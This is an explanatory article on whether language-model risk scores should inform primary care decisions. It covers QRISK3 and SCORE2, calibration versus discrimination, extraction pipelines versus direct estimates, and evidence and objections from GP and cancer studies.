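# Language-Model Risk Scores in Primary Care: The Case For and Against

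## What risk stratification in primary care is, and what language models add

Risk stratification means sorting patients by their estimated chance of a future or undiagnosed health problem, to guide their care. Primary care is the first-contact and continuing care that general practitioners (GPs), family doctors, nurses and clinical officers provide. Risk stratification in this setting usually relies on a risk score, which is a number or category for a patient's chance of a specific outcome within a set period, such as "an 11% chance of heart disease or stroke in the next ten years" or "high risk of an emergency admission this year". English practices have long had such scores in their computer systems, and the first version of the cardiovascular formula they now use dates from 2007. Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, are newer and can work with the parts of a medical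 record written in ordinary prose, which the older formulas cannot.

### Four uses

The first use of risk stratification is to select patients for proactive care. Software uses routine data to score every patient registered with a practice on their chance of an emergency hospital admission. Staff then offer a review or a care plan to the patients with the highest scores first. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, describe these tools as widespread in UK general practice. The hope is to prevent admissions for conditions that good primary care can often control, such as diabetes, epilepsy and high blood pressure. England put more than £480 million into one scheme of this kind between 2014 and 2017, though the effect of the tools remains poorly understood.

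Each disease formula estimates one patient's risk of one disease. The two most relevant here, QRISK3 in England and SCORE2 in Europe, estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, fitted QRISK3 to the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 at 981 practices, then tested it on 2.67 million patients at 328 other practices. It uses about twenty inputs, including age, blood pressure, migraine and steroid tablets. SCORE2 is for people aged 40 to 69 and uses only age, sex, smoking status, systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. According to the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), it draws on 45 cohort studies with more than 670,000 participants and has four versions, for regions of low, moderate, high and very high risk. Scores from the two formulas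 are not directly comparable, because QRISK3 counts angina, which made up 42% of the events in its development data, while SCORE2 counts cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes.

A third use of risk scores is to flag cancer that may already be present but undiagnosed. A program scans diagnoses, prescriptions and test results for suspicious combinations, such as weight loss with new anaemia, and prompts the GP to consider a test or an urgent referral.

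Finally, practices sort appointment requests by urgency. A patient describes a problem by telephone or in an online form, and a person or a program decides whether it needs attention today, this week or at a routine appointment. The decision concerns risk over the next few hours or days. The main input is the patient's own account, and a formula that needs a cholesterol value and a date of birth can use very little of it.

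### One patient and one score

One worked example in the QRISK3 paper is a 55-year-old white woman who smokes 10 to 19 cigarettes a day. A parent or sibling had coronary heart disease before the age of 60. Her body mass index is 24.9, her systolic blood pressure is 130, and her ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is 3.2. She has no diabetes and takes no blood pressure medication, but her blood pressure readings vary widely between visits, with a standard deviation of 22 compared with an average of about 9 for women in the study.

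In England, her practice would score her risk by following the guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service. NICE tells practices to search systematically for people at risk rather than rely on whoever happens to come in. The practice first makes a rough estimate from risk factors already in the record, then prioritises people whose estimate is 10% or more for a full assessment. The woman can decline that assessment. If she accepts, a nurse or doctor updates her measurements and runs QRISK3.

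The arithmetic has this form:

ten-year risk = 1 − S₀^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is the proportion of people at a baseline level of risk who remain free of cardiovascular disease for ten years. Each x is one of the patient's inputs, and each β is that input's weight, estimated from the study data. Raising e to the power of a weight gives a hazard ratio, the factor by which that input multiplies the rate of events at any moment. For women at the average age of the study population, smoking 10 to 19 cigarettes a day has a hazard ratio of 1.95 compared with not smoking, and a family history of early heart disease has a hazard ratio of 1.58. Men and women have separate equations, and some weights change with age.

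For this woman, the full version of QRISK3 gives 11%. A version that leaves out the variability of her blood pressure gives 10% after rounding, and the paper lists her among the patients whom the choice of version moves across the 10% line. That line is the treatment threshold, at or above which NICE recommends that clinicians offer atorvastatin 20 mg, a daily tablet that lowers cholesterol. The clinician should discuss lifestyle with her before making the offer. Smoking is an obvious subject in her case, since the hazard ratio for a former smoker is 1.14. She can ask for a new score after she has tried to change her lifestyle.

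NICE's leaflet for the conversation that follows, *Should I take a statin?*, explains the choice using groups of 100 people. Of 100 people with a score of 10%, about 10 will develop heart disease or have a stroke over ten years if none of them takes a statin. If all of them take one, about 6 still will and about 4 will avoid it. The other 90 would have stayed well either way. About 2 in 100 get muscle pain because of the drug (another 26 would have had muscle pain anyway), and about 1 in 100 develops type 2 diabetes because of it. Nobody can predict which of these outcomes she will have.

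She may decide that 4 in 100 is not worth a tablet every day, in which case the GP records her choice and advises another assessment later. Someone with a score of 8% may want the tablet, and NICE says a score below 10% should not by itself rule it out. Patients and GPs can use the score to discuss how large the risk is and whether to treat it, but only if the score is accurate.

### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

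A score can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first, discrimination, is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. For example, if five patients have scores of 24%, 15%, 12%, 6% and 3%, and the first and third later have a heart attack, there are six ways to pair a patient who had one with a patient who did not. The patient who had the heart attack has the higher score in five of these pairs, all but the one with 12% and 15%. Five out of six, or 0.83, is the AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Studies that follow people over years report a similar measure, the C statistic.

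QRISK3 has a C statistic of 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. These figures are high partly because the population ranges in age from 25 to 84, and an 80-year-old is easy to rank above a 30-year-old. Among people with type 2 diabetes, who are more alike, the figure falls to 0.70. The NICE committee chose QRISK3 as the best of the tools it compared, but agreed that no tool is very good at distinguishing people who will have an event from those who will not.

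Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a score is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a score of 10% go on to have the outcome. In the QRISK3 test practices, the average prediction for women was 4.7% and the observed risk was 5.8%, so the formula slightly underestimated their risk overall.

Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. For example, a score that stated every patient's risk at three times its true value would still rank patients correctly by risk.

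| Group of 100 patients | True risk | Stated risk | Patients who have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 2 |
| B | 5% | 15% | 5 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 10 |

The tripled scores rank the groups in exactly the order of their true risks. The AUROC is 0.67 for both the true and the tripled risks because it depends only on order. But at a treatment threshold of 10%, accurate scores would lead clinicians to offer statins only to group C, while the tripled scores would lead them to offer statins to everyone in group B as well. Clinicians would tell a patient in group B that her risk was 15%. The NICE leaflet's diagram for that risk shows a statin preventing illness in 5 people in 100, but only 5 in 100 people in group B would become ill without one.

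Anyone with outcome data can easily correct this fault by dividing the scores by three, though that would not fix a poor ranking. Without outcome data, nobody would know that the scores were wrong.

Ranking and calibration also differ in real formulas, though less sharply. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested three cardiovascular formulas on almost 64,000 Chinese men. Their C statistics were nearly identical, at 0.675, 0.685 and 0.685, but the older American formula, the pooled cohort equations (PCE), overestimated the men's risk by 34.9%, and its successor, PREVENT, underestimated it by 29.4%. The same difference can appear when one formula is applied to several groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, applied PREVENT to 361,778 primary care patients in California and reported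 a calibration slope for each ethnic group. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that fewer people had events than the formula predicted. Patients with no ethnicity on record had the highest C statistic for total cardiovascular disease, 0.84, but also the slope furthest from 1, at 0.71.

Calibration also depends on what treatment people received. In any long study, some patients start statins, which lowers the observed risk. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that, in a large American cohort, the older PCE formula overestimated risk overall but was close for patients who took no statin. PREVENT underestimated the risk for those patients. A patient deciding whether to start a statin needs to know their risk without one.

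Treatment thresholds are chosen, and they change. NICE halved its risk threshold for statin treatment from 20% to 10% in 2014 (Pate, Emsley and van Staa, 2020, *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing*). The 2026 American guideline went lower still, with lipid-lowering treatment recommended from a ten-year risk of 5% and considered reasonable from 3%, after a discussion (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*). This is partly because the formula changed. PREVENT's estimates run about 40% to 50% below those of the PCE, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), so a 3% cut-off on PREVENT selects about as many American adults as 5% did on the PCE. Because a threshold is tied to a particular formula, there is no reason to apply NICE's 10% to a number from another source, such as a language model, until someone has shown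 that the two numbers mean the same thing.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have, or will have, the outcome. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have an undiagnosed cancer, and a program flags 100 people, including 8 of those 10. Its positive predictive value is 8%, and the other 92 people it flagged do not have cancer. If the cancer were a tenth as common, there would be 10 cases in 10,000 patients. A program that flagged the same shares of sick and healthy people would again find 8 cases, but it would also flag about 928 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would fall below 1%. This is why a tool that works well in a hospital clinic can work poorly in general practice, where most people with a symptom do not have the disease the doctor is worried about.

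### Three ways in for a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and it produces an answer by repeating that prediction. Ferreira Santos and Dores (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention*, explain that models for medical use are usually trained in three stages, first on general text, then on selected medical material such as guidelines and anonymised notes, and finally on ratings from human reviewers. They contrast these models with tools like SCORE2, which apply a fixed equation and return the same number for the same inputs. A language model has no such equation for cardiovascular risk. When it writes "11%", it is producing a likely continuation of the preceding text. That figure may reflect a great deal of medical knowledge, but it may also be wrong even when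 the answer reads fluently.

A language model adds the ability to use free text. Suppose the 55-year-old woman's family history appears only in a hospital letter in her record, in a sentence about her mother's heart attack at 57, and nobody entered the corresponding code. QRISK3 run on the coded record would treat her as having no family history. If the average hazard ratio of 1.58 held at her age, her score would fall from 11% to about 7%, and she would drop off the list of people to invite. There are three ways to use a language model on the letter.

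In a direct estimate, the language model assesses the risk itself, without a formula fitted to patient outcomes. It takes all or part of the patient's record and a question such as "what is this patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease?" and returns a percentage or a category, often with a short explanation. This method is the quickest to set up and the most flexible, because users can ask about any outcome, including the many for which no formula exists. An urgency category for an appointment request is also a direct estimate if the model assigns it from the patient's message.

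In an extraction pipeline, the language model reads the same text but returns only the inputs for a risk formula, such as age 55, current smoker, systolic pressure 130, and mother with a heart attack at 57. Ordinary software then uses those values to calculate the score with QRISK3 or SCORE2. A clinician can check each value against the record. The software also needs a rule for when not to use the formula, since SCORE2 is not meant for people who already have cardiovascular disease, and NICE advises against using a risk tool for people with type 1 diabetes. A chatbot that sends the values it extracts to a calculator and reports the result is also an extraction pipeline, even if the user sees only a conversation.

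Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*. They wrote 30 fictional clinic notes of 100 to 200 words and gave them to eleven language models, in Portuguese and in English. Each model had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, state a ten-year risk where it did, and assign one of three risk categories. The instructions did not contain the SCORE2 equation, so the models had to rely on their training. For the 20 notes where SCORE2 applied, the researchers also entered each model's extracted values into a spreadsheet with the published SCORE2 coefficients. With the same models and notes, the spreadsheet's categories agreed better with those of a panel of cardiologists than the models' own categories did.

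The third way is an outcome-trained model, which is fitted to records of what later happened to patients and uses a patient's history to estimate the probability of a named outcome. One method trains an existing language model further on notes from patients whose outcomes are known, so that it returns a probability instead of text. Another uses only the architecture, the transformer, and trains it from scratch on medical histories, with diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in date order instead of words. Such a model learns to predict the next medical event much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

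An outcome-trained model is statistically similar to QRISK3. Both are fitted to real patients' outcomes, and both need to be tested for discrimination and calibration on people whose data were not used in the fitting. QRISK3 is easier for an outsider to inspect, because its weights fit on a page and its developers have published the source code. A transformer has millions or billions of parameters, and a GP who wonders why it gave a risk of 11% cannot look up how much smoking contributed.

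Evidence about one of these three routes has little bearing on the others. A good result for an extraction pipeline mostly shows that a language model can find a blood pressure in a letter, and gives no support to a risk percentage that the model estimates directly. Similarly, a poor direct estimate doesn't count against a transformer that researchers have fitted to millions of patient histories. People arguing for or against language-model risk scores often overlook this.

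### The question in dispute

The proposal is to use these outputs as clinical decision support. The software would show a GP or nurse a patient's risk when they are deciding whether to prescribe, test, refer or call the patient in. The clinician would give the risk some weight, as many now do with QRISK3, but could disagree with it, and the patient could still decline what the clinician recommends.

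Fully autonomous decision-making is a different proposal, in which software would start a treatment, refuse a referral or close an appointment request without a clinician. Someone can oppose this completely and still want clinicians to see a risk score. Ferreira Santos and Dores see real promise in language models for prevention, but they call them unreliable for autonomous decisions and would allow them only as supervised aids.

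The boundary is less clear in practice, because a clinician can only supervise what reaches her. If a score determines who gets a call, the people at the bottom of the list don't get one, and no one has looked at their records and agreed. The same holds for a message that a program files as routine. Discussing the older formulas, NICE's committee said it was particularly important that people are not wrongly taken to be at low risk. If the woman of 55 scores 7% instead of 11%, she may never have the conversation in which she and her GP could question the number.

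## The case for letting language-model risk scores inform decisions

Supporters of language-model risk scores start from the patients who already miss a conversation about treatment because nobody has worked out their risk. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Validated risk scores exist, but clinicians underuse them.
2. Clinicians who estimate risk without a score often get it wrong.
3. Much of the information that bears on risk sits in free text, which older software cannot use.
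4. A language model can read every record in a practice at low cost.
5. The fair comparison is therefore with what practices do today.
6. A clinician still decides, so the score only has to improve her judgement.

Researchers who build and test these systems make most of this case. Ferreira Santos and Dores, both cardiologists, make nearly all of it in their review. They argue that doctors are short of time, that the relevant facts are scattered across the record, and that a model could gather them and flag gaps in care. Ferreira Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026) are blunter in *Accuracy of commercial large language models in cardiovascular risk stratification*, a pilot study on fictional patients that describes clinicians as often relying on "subjective, error-prone judgment". Cancer researchers have developed the point about free text. Few of these researchers want a language model to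 state the risk itself. Ferreira Santos and Dores, for instance, favour an extraction pipeline.

Public bodies in England support part of this case. NICE's *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025) makes the systematic search for people at risk a quality standard for general practices. In *Cardiovascular Diseases*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) backed using GP data to find gaps in diagnosis and management. Both endorse searching records systematically, but a conventional search of coded data would satisfy them.

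### How often clinicians calculate risk

*Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* used the records of 383,416 patients at 227 practices to examine the use of QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3. A coded QRISK2 score followed only 21.4% of cholesterol results within 60 days, and only 30.5% of the statin prescriptions that doctors started in that time had one. The share of patients with a score was higher, at about a third, because patients without one had more repeat tests. The records also miss any scores that GPs calculated but did not save.

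Doctors also use risk scores more than they used to. Pate and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of people starting a statin in England before 2010 had a coded risk score, but by 2017–18 the share was 66%. Figures from recent surveys are higher. In *Knowledge, Use, and Barriers in Dyslipidemia Management*, 84.6% of respondents in general practice said they often or always used SCORE2 calculators. Balasooriya, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Lipid management and cardiovascular risk assessment*, interviewed doctors in seven countries, and 84% of the 69 general physicians said they estimated risk before deciding on preventive treatment. Those physicians came from a convenience sample at hospitals, and doctors may overstate how closely they follow guidelines. Ferreira Santos and Dores claim that fewer than half of physicians regularly use a cardiovascular calculator, but they rely on a survey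 published in 2009.

Cancer risk calculators are more clearly underused. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) asked 157 GPs and GP trainees in England about these tools. Most had heard of them, but only 47 knew of one in their practice's record system, and only 28 (18% of the 157) used it at least sometimes.

### Clinicians' own estimates

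In *Cardiovascular risk assessment and risk factor control in patients with hypertension*, Vinereanu, Camafort and colleagues (2026) had 513 physicians in six European countries use their own judgement to assign a risk category to patients with high blood pressure. General practitioners saw 71% of the 9,307 patients. The researchers derived each patient's category from European guidelines and SCORE2, or its version for people aged 70 and over. The physicians' category was too low for 71.8% of patients and correct for 26.7%.

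This tests the doctors' ability to estimate risk less than it appears to. Nearly a third of the patients had coronary artery disease and a third had type 2 diabetes, and the guidelines place many such people in the upper categories without any calculation. A doctor who rated a man with angina too low had failed to apply a rule, and a search for the diagnosis code would catch the mistake. The share of patients rated too low also depends on the standard used. By the older SCORE formula, the same doctors rated 54.3% of the same patients too low.

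In *Providing clinicians with a patient's 10-year cardiovascular risk improves their statin prescribing*, an experiment from 2013, 243 primary care doctors estimated fictional patients' ten-year risks without help. One patient had a risk of 2% by the Framingham formula, an American forerunner of today's scores, and over three quarters of the doctors put her at 9.5% or more. Two others had risks of 21% and 7%, but the doctors' average estimates for them were 19.3% and 19.7%. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would not correct these errors, because the average estimates were almost the same for two patients when one had three times the other's risk.

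GPs also estimated cancer risk poorly, usually putting it too high. Kostopoulou and colleagues gave each GP 20 written cases with possible symptoms of bowel cancer and compared their estimates with those of QCancer, a formula that estimates the chance that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer. The GPs' estimates were higher than QCancer's in 70% of answers and lower in 23%. In the first of two sessions, the average gap was 17 percentage points. The patients were invented and had no outcomes, so this study, like the other two, measures how far GPs' estimates were from a formula's. Even so, the errors are large enough that the second step of the argument is the best supported.

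### High-risk patients without treatment

Supporters also cite the number of people at high risk who go untreated. The *CVDPREVENT Annual Audit Report* (2025) from HQIP, which commissions England's national clinical audits, covers people with no recorded cardiovascular disease who have a QRISK score of 10% or more, chronic kidney disease or higher-risk diabetes. In March 2025, 56.7% of them had a current prescription for a lipid-lowering drug, and about 3.5 million did not. In the previous year's audit (HQIP, 2024), the figure was 62% among people with a QRISK score above 20%.

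This gap is real, but it is weak evidence for the argument, because all 3.5 million patients already have a score or a diagnosis on record that marks them as high risk. The lack of a risk score was not what kept them from getting a statin. The percentage also does not separate patients who declined the drug from those who were never offered it.

Missed diagnoses are better evidence. The same audit found over a million people with a blood pressure reading of at least 140/90 but no diagnosis of hypertension, and over 225,000 with low results on their last two kidney tests but no diagnosis of kidney disease. HQIP recommends that local health boards use patient records to look for such people. But blood pressure readings and kidney results are already in coded fields, so ordinary software can find these people without a language model.

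### What only the text contains

A language model is needed specifically when the important fact is written in prose. Funston, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models to identify prediagnostic clinical features of ovarian cancer*, compared 136 American women with ovarian cancer to 1,360 women of similar age without it. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the notes from the year before each diagnosis for 17 symptoms and signs.

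| Symptom | Cancer, codes only | Cancer, codes or text | No cancer, codes or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloating | 10.3% | 52.2% | 19.6% |
| Loss of appetite | 0.7% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Feeling full early | 2.2% | 25.0% | 4.3% |

Loss of appetite was coded in one woman's record but mentioned in the notes of 49. Adding the text to the codes raised the number of features significantly more common in women with cancer from 8 to 14, out of 17. Similarly, *Symptoms and signs of lung cancer prior to diagnosis* found that 20 of 22 features were recorded for more patients in notes than in codes. In British GP records, Price, Stapley and colleagues (2016) found that 38% of entries for abdominal pain, jaundice and visible blood in the urine existed only as text (*Is omission of free text records a possible source of data loss*). The code beside the text was often administrative, such as "telephone call",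 or was for another problem.

In an invented example, a woman of 61 contacts her practice three times in four months. When she phones about her blood pressure tablets, she tells the GP that she feels bloated. A nurse changing a dressing notes that she has lost her appetite. At a visit about a painful knee, a second GP notes that she feels full after a few mouthfuls. The coded record contains only a telephone call, a dressing change and knee pain, so a tool that reads codes would miss all three symptoms. A language model could list them from the written notes, with their dates, for the next clinician who opens her record.

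The table shows roughly how much they matter. Feeling full early is about 5.9 times as common in the women with cancer (25.0% against 4.3%), so finding it multiplies the odds of cancer by about 5.9. The factors for bloating and loss of appetite are about 2.7 and 2.4. Suppose 5 in 10,000 women of her age have an undiagnosed ovarian cancer. Early fullness alone would raise her risk from 0.05% to about 0.3%. If all three symptoms counted in full, the factors would multiply to about 38 and her risk would be about 1.9%.

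The 1.9% estimate is probably too high, because the symptoms tend to occur together and Funston and colleagues did not study combinations. The women with cancer also had a median of 13 visits in the year, compared with 7 for the others, which gave clinicians more chances to record a symptom. Even 1.9% is below NICE's 3% risk threshold for an urgent cancer referral. But it could still lead a GP to ask about the symptoms and order a test, which is enough for the supporters' argument.

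Adding text to an old formula can make its scores less accurate, however. Price and colleagues found that GPs tend to code the symptoms they think important and leave the others in the text. Jaundice had a positive predictive value for pancreatic cancer of 12.8% in coded entries alone, and 6.3% when the researchers added the text. If a language model finds jaundice in a note and passes it to a formula fitted to coded entries, the result could be about twice the true risk. Developers would have to refit the formula to data that include text. Funston and colleagues accept that larger studies must first show whether text improves the accuracy of cancer risk tools.

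Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) object in *SurvivEHR* that most of the older scores predict one disease from a patient's current characteristics, while many patients have several long-term conditions that interact. Their transformer, an outcome-trained model, learned from 7.6 billion coded events in the records of 23 million UK patients. Their work supports using whole patient histories, but not the claim that the missing information is in free text, because the model doesn't rely on any.

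### Reading every record, and the comparison with present practice

A practice with 10,000 patients would need nearly 1,700 hours to review every record by hand at ten minutes each, roughly a working year for one person. Nobody does this. Ferreira Santos and Dores argue that language models lower the marginal cost of such surveillance, although they give no figures. The total cost also includes a clinician's time to check each patient the model flags, and the appointments or tests that some of them will need.

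Even a mediocre score might help a patient whose risk nobody would otherwise assess, so supporters compare language models with present practice and object to demands for near-perfect accuracy. But present practice differs from patient to patient. The comparison favours the model for the 61-year-old, whose symptoms would otherwise go unconnected. A man whose nurse runs QRISK3 at a health check already has a validated score, and a language model would have to improve on that. This part of the argument weakens as more practices calculate cardiovascular risk routinely.

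There is some evidence that clinicians make better decisions with a risk score than without one. After Kostopoulou and colleagues showed GPs the QCancer score, the share of appropriate referral decisions rose from 63% to 68%. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* reports a later experiment in which the share rose from 68.7% to 74.7%, mainly because GPs became less uncertain and more willing not to refer. Both experiments used written cases and a conventional algorithm. The first also defined an appropriate decision as referring when the QCancer score was 3% or more and not referring when it was lower, so the GPs improved by agreeing with the number they had just seen. The results support showing clinicians a good score, but neither experiment tested whether a language model's score is good enough.

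The GPs in the first experiment reversed a decision in 3% of answers. They were more likely to change how inclined they were to refer when the algorithm's estimate was higher than their own than when it was lower, with odds about three times as high. Supporters can fairly say that these clinicians were still deciding for themselves, though that independence also limits how much good a score can do.

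### Why scores go unused

The argument's weakest assumption is that a better way to calculate risk would end underuse. Some doctors have a calculator but don't believe in it. *Barriers to apply cardiovascular prediction rules in primary care*, a 2007 survey, found that 58% of physicians called a single risk value an oversimplification. Among the GPs in Kostopoulou and colleagues' study who had access to a cancer calculator, those who never used it rated such tools 4.6 out of 9 on average, while the four who always used it rated them 8.3.

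Other obstacles lie outside the calculation. *Implementing WHO PEN in primary health in Moldova*, an evaluation of a World Health Organization programme for chronic disease, describes clinics where staff could not score patients on the day of their visit because cholesterol results came late, and some patients declined to return. Staff sometimes calculated the risk mechanically, to meet a performance indicator. A language model cannot extract a cholesterol value that is not yet available, and it cannot make patients take their medication. In *Knowledge, Use, and Barriers in Dyslipidemia Management*, 86.3% of clinicians named patients' failure to keep to treatment as a barrier to reaching cholesterol targets.

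Supporters answer that the main obstacle is lack of time, which software can remove. Ferreira Santos and Dores want the system to flag a gap in care during routine review of the record, so the doctor does not need to stop and ask for a score. Kostopoulou and colleagues also think the barriers are mostly practical, because GPs who had seen the algorithm at work were generally positive about it. Of the 80 who had read how its developers built and tested it, 72 said they would like one in their practice.

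This is a good answer for a busy GP who would use a score if it were already on the screen, but it does less for a doctor who rejects the guideline or a patient who does not want the drug. Training can also increase the use of scores. *Capacity building of health care professionals to perform interprofessional management* reports on a training programme in Ukraine. In participating clinics, which used printed SCORE tables, the share of patients with a recorded cardiovascular risk rose from about a fifth to almost two thirds. The comparison clinics recorded none before or after.

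## The case against letting language-model risk scores inform decisions

An accurate risk score, shown at the right moment, can still fail to help the patient. Much of the case against language-model scores rests on this possibility, which also exists for QRISK3. Among the critics, statisticians who study prediction models object to choosing treatments by predicted risk, while some GPs and health-services researchers think practices already spend too much time looking for people at risk.

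The professional bodies want regulation and a say in how developers use patients' records, but not a ban. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) accepts that AI could support general practice and asks for national guidance on matters such as liability. In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, its Australian counterpart, the RACGP, says AI has "great potential". But *AI walks into the doctor's office … but GPs say not so fast*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the RACGP has also told GPs to be "extremely careful" with conversational AI for now.

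### High risk and likely benefit

Whether to treat a patient depends on how much the treatment would change their risk, and a risk score leaves that out. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls such gaps "causal blind spots" in the use of prediction models for treatment decisions.

Suppose a practice can offer home visits to one of two patients. Patient A has advanced heart failure and a 30% chance of an emergency admission this year. He already sees a specialist nurse, so the visits would only cut his risk to 28.5%. Patient B has asthma, uses her inhaler wrongly and has a 15% chance of an admission. The visits would cut her risk to 10.5%.

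| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without visits | 30% | 15% |
| Risk with visits | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| Reduction | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Similar patients to visit to spare one an admission | 67 | 22 |

A list ranked by risk puts A first, although B would gain three times as much. A more accurate score would not help, because both risks in the example are already exactly right.

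A patient's benefit from treatment is their risk multiplied by the relative reduction in that risk. If patient A has twice patient B's risk, but the relative reduction is six times as large for B, then B benefits three times as much. Ranking by risk picks the right patients when a treatment has much the same relative effect on everyone, but it can fail badly when the sickest patients respond least. Statins have a fairly similar relative effect across patients, and by the NICE leaflet's figures people at higher risk gain more from them. Efforts to prevent emergency admissions probably vary more in their effect, since staff may already have done most of what they can for the highest-risk patients. In the Welsh trial of PRISM, a tool that predicts the risk of emergency admission, emergency admissions went up.

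Past treatment can also make a score misleading. Suppose GPs have always treated patients who have a certain warning sign, and the treatment halves their risk from 20% to 10%. A model trained on those patients' outcomes would give such a patient a risk of 10%. A GP who withheld the treatment because 10% seemed too low to justify it would leave the patient with a risk of 20%. Statisticians address this with prediction under interventions, which estimates the patient's risk with and without the treatment. Developers need trial results for this, or strong assumptions about why only some past patients got the treatment.

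Supporters can rightly reply that all this applies to every risk score, including QRISK3, which practices already use. But trials have measured how much statins reduce the risk that QRISK3 estimates, and NICE took both the risk and the reduction into account in its advice. A language model will estimate the risk of any outcome a user names, including those for which nobody has shown that a treatment works. A direct estimate also comes with no definition of the treatment it assumes. A GP could ask for the risk with and without the drug, but the difference between two uncertain estimates is usually less certain than either.

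The objection is weaker for undiagnosed cancer, because a high score leads first to a test that can show whether the cancer exists.

### Whose time the extra patients take

Finding more people at high risk helps only if someone has time to see them and something effective to offer. Martin, Johansson and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Sacrificing patient care for prevention* that GPs under the present pressure should keep their limited time for people who are ill and not be "tied up" with prevention, including statin prescriptions. The quoted phrase is from Wyber's (2025) summary in *Prevention*, an Australian reply that rejects the argument.

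Suppose a language model finds 300 more people in a practice with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%, and a clinician spends 10 minutes checking each record and 20 minutes with each patient. That would take 150 hours, the equivalent of 900 ten-minute appointments. If all 300 people took a statin for ten years, about 12 of them would avoid heart disease or a stroke, according to the NICE leaflet's figures. If half declined or soon stopped, about 6 would.

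This could well be a good use of the time, depending on what the other 900 callers wanted, but a study of the score alone would not count those callers. English practices also already have a backlog of this kind, the 3.5 million untreated people in the national audit. A practice that has not worked through its share of them gains little from a longer list.

Wyber answers that prevention is core work for GPs. In an Australian survey for 2025, 99% of GPs offered preventive services and 84% of respondents wanted to offer more. But GPs who want to do more prevention may still have no free appointments. A stronger reply is that scarce appointments make it more important to choose the right patients. A good score could let a practice see fewer people for the same benefit. It can also save work elsewhere, as when GPs in the later cancer experiment became more willing not to refer. This reply holds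 only if the score picks out the patients who would gain most, so it faces the problem of patients A and B.

The capacity argument applies to all risk scores, but language models make it more pressing. A practice that runs QRISK3 looks for one kind of problem. With a language model, it could search every record for dozens of problems at little extra cost, but it would still have the same number of appointments.

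### What a formula already does

Ordinary software can compute a QRISK3 score when the inputs are already coded. A language model that estimates risk from the same fields is worth using only if it does better than that software.

A supplier can also update a language model at any time, whereas a formula stays the same until its developers publish a new version. The RCGP asked regulators to define when updates, retraining or drift in performance should trigger a new validation, in evidence to a UK commission on regulating AI in healthcare. It also wanted AI tools in general practice to count by default as at least Class II medical devices, above the lowest risk category.

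Lin (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Handle the Complexity of Family Medicine?*, relayed the view of Richard Young and colleagues that AI would probably work in primary care on narrow tasks with clean data, but might struggle with noisy records and vague symptoms. If they are right, AI does best on tasks that a formula can already handle. In the ovarian cancer study, however, GPT-4o found many vague symptoms in ordinary clinic notes, which counts against the prediction that AI might struggle with such data.

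Practices can sometimes fill gaps in a coded record by simpler means. For example, the 55-year-old woman's family history is only in a hospital letter, but staff could text her to ask whether a parent or sibling had early heart disease, then add her answer permanently to the coded record.

Some of the most ambitious new models, including SurvivEHR and Foresight, learned from coded events and do not use free text. Foresight was trained on data from almost the whole population of England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* quotes a description of that data as "broad but shallow" and lists clinicians' notes among the sources the team hopes to add. The obvious alternative to such a model is a conventional statistical model fitted to the same codes.

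Supporters have a good answer when a fact is recorded only in free text, as loss of appetite usually was in the ovarian cancer study. A search for "appetite" would also return every patient whose doctor wrote "no loss of appetite". Many outcomes also have no existing formula. So the simpler-means argument, which is aimed at language models in particular, is convincing for coded inputs but much weaker for free text.

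### What the GP knows

Family doctors also object that the record leaves out much of what they know. A GP may remember that a man stopped taking his tablets after his wife died, or that he always plays down his pain. Lin quotes a fellow family physician, Aaron Saguil, who wrote that no language model could yet deal with a complex patient "from the vantage point of a longitudinal relationship". In the same article, Lin reports advice from Steven Waldren, chief medical informatics officer of the American Academy of Family Physicians, to use language models only in low-risk, nonclinical situations for now.

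These doctors do not claim to know more medicine than the software. Lind, who edits the GP magazine Pulse, reports in *NHS must resist the urge to replace GPs with AI* that four language models scored between 95% and 99% on 100 questions in the style of the GP licensing exam's knowledge test. The average GP mark was 73%. Lind points out that candidates must also pass a simulated consultation and a workplace assessment.

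But many patients have no long relationship with one doctor, and a language model could at least connect their visits. Physicians' own judgement is also fallible. In the European study of high blood pressure, they put most patients in too low a risk category.

Bereavement is not an input to QRISK3, but a GP can check the list of inputs and allow for it herself. When a language model estimates risk from the whole record, she cannot tell whether a nurse's note about the funeral has already raised the estimate. She may count the bereavement twice or leave it out altogether. An extraction pipeline avoids this problem.

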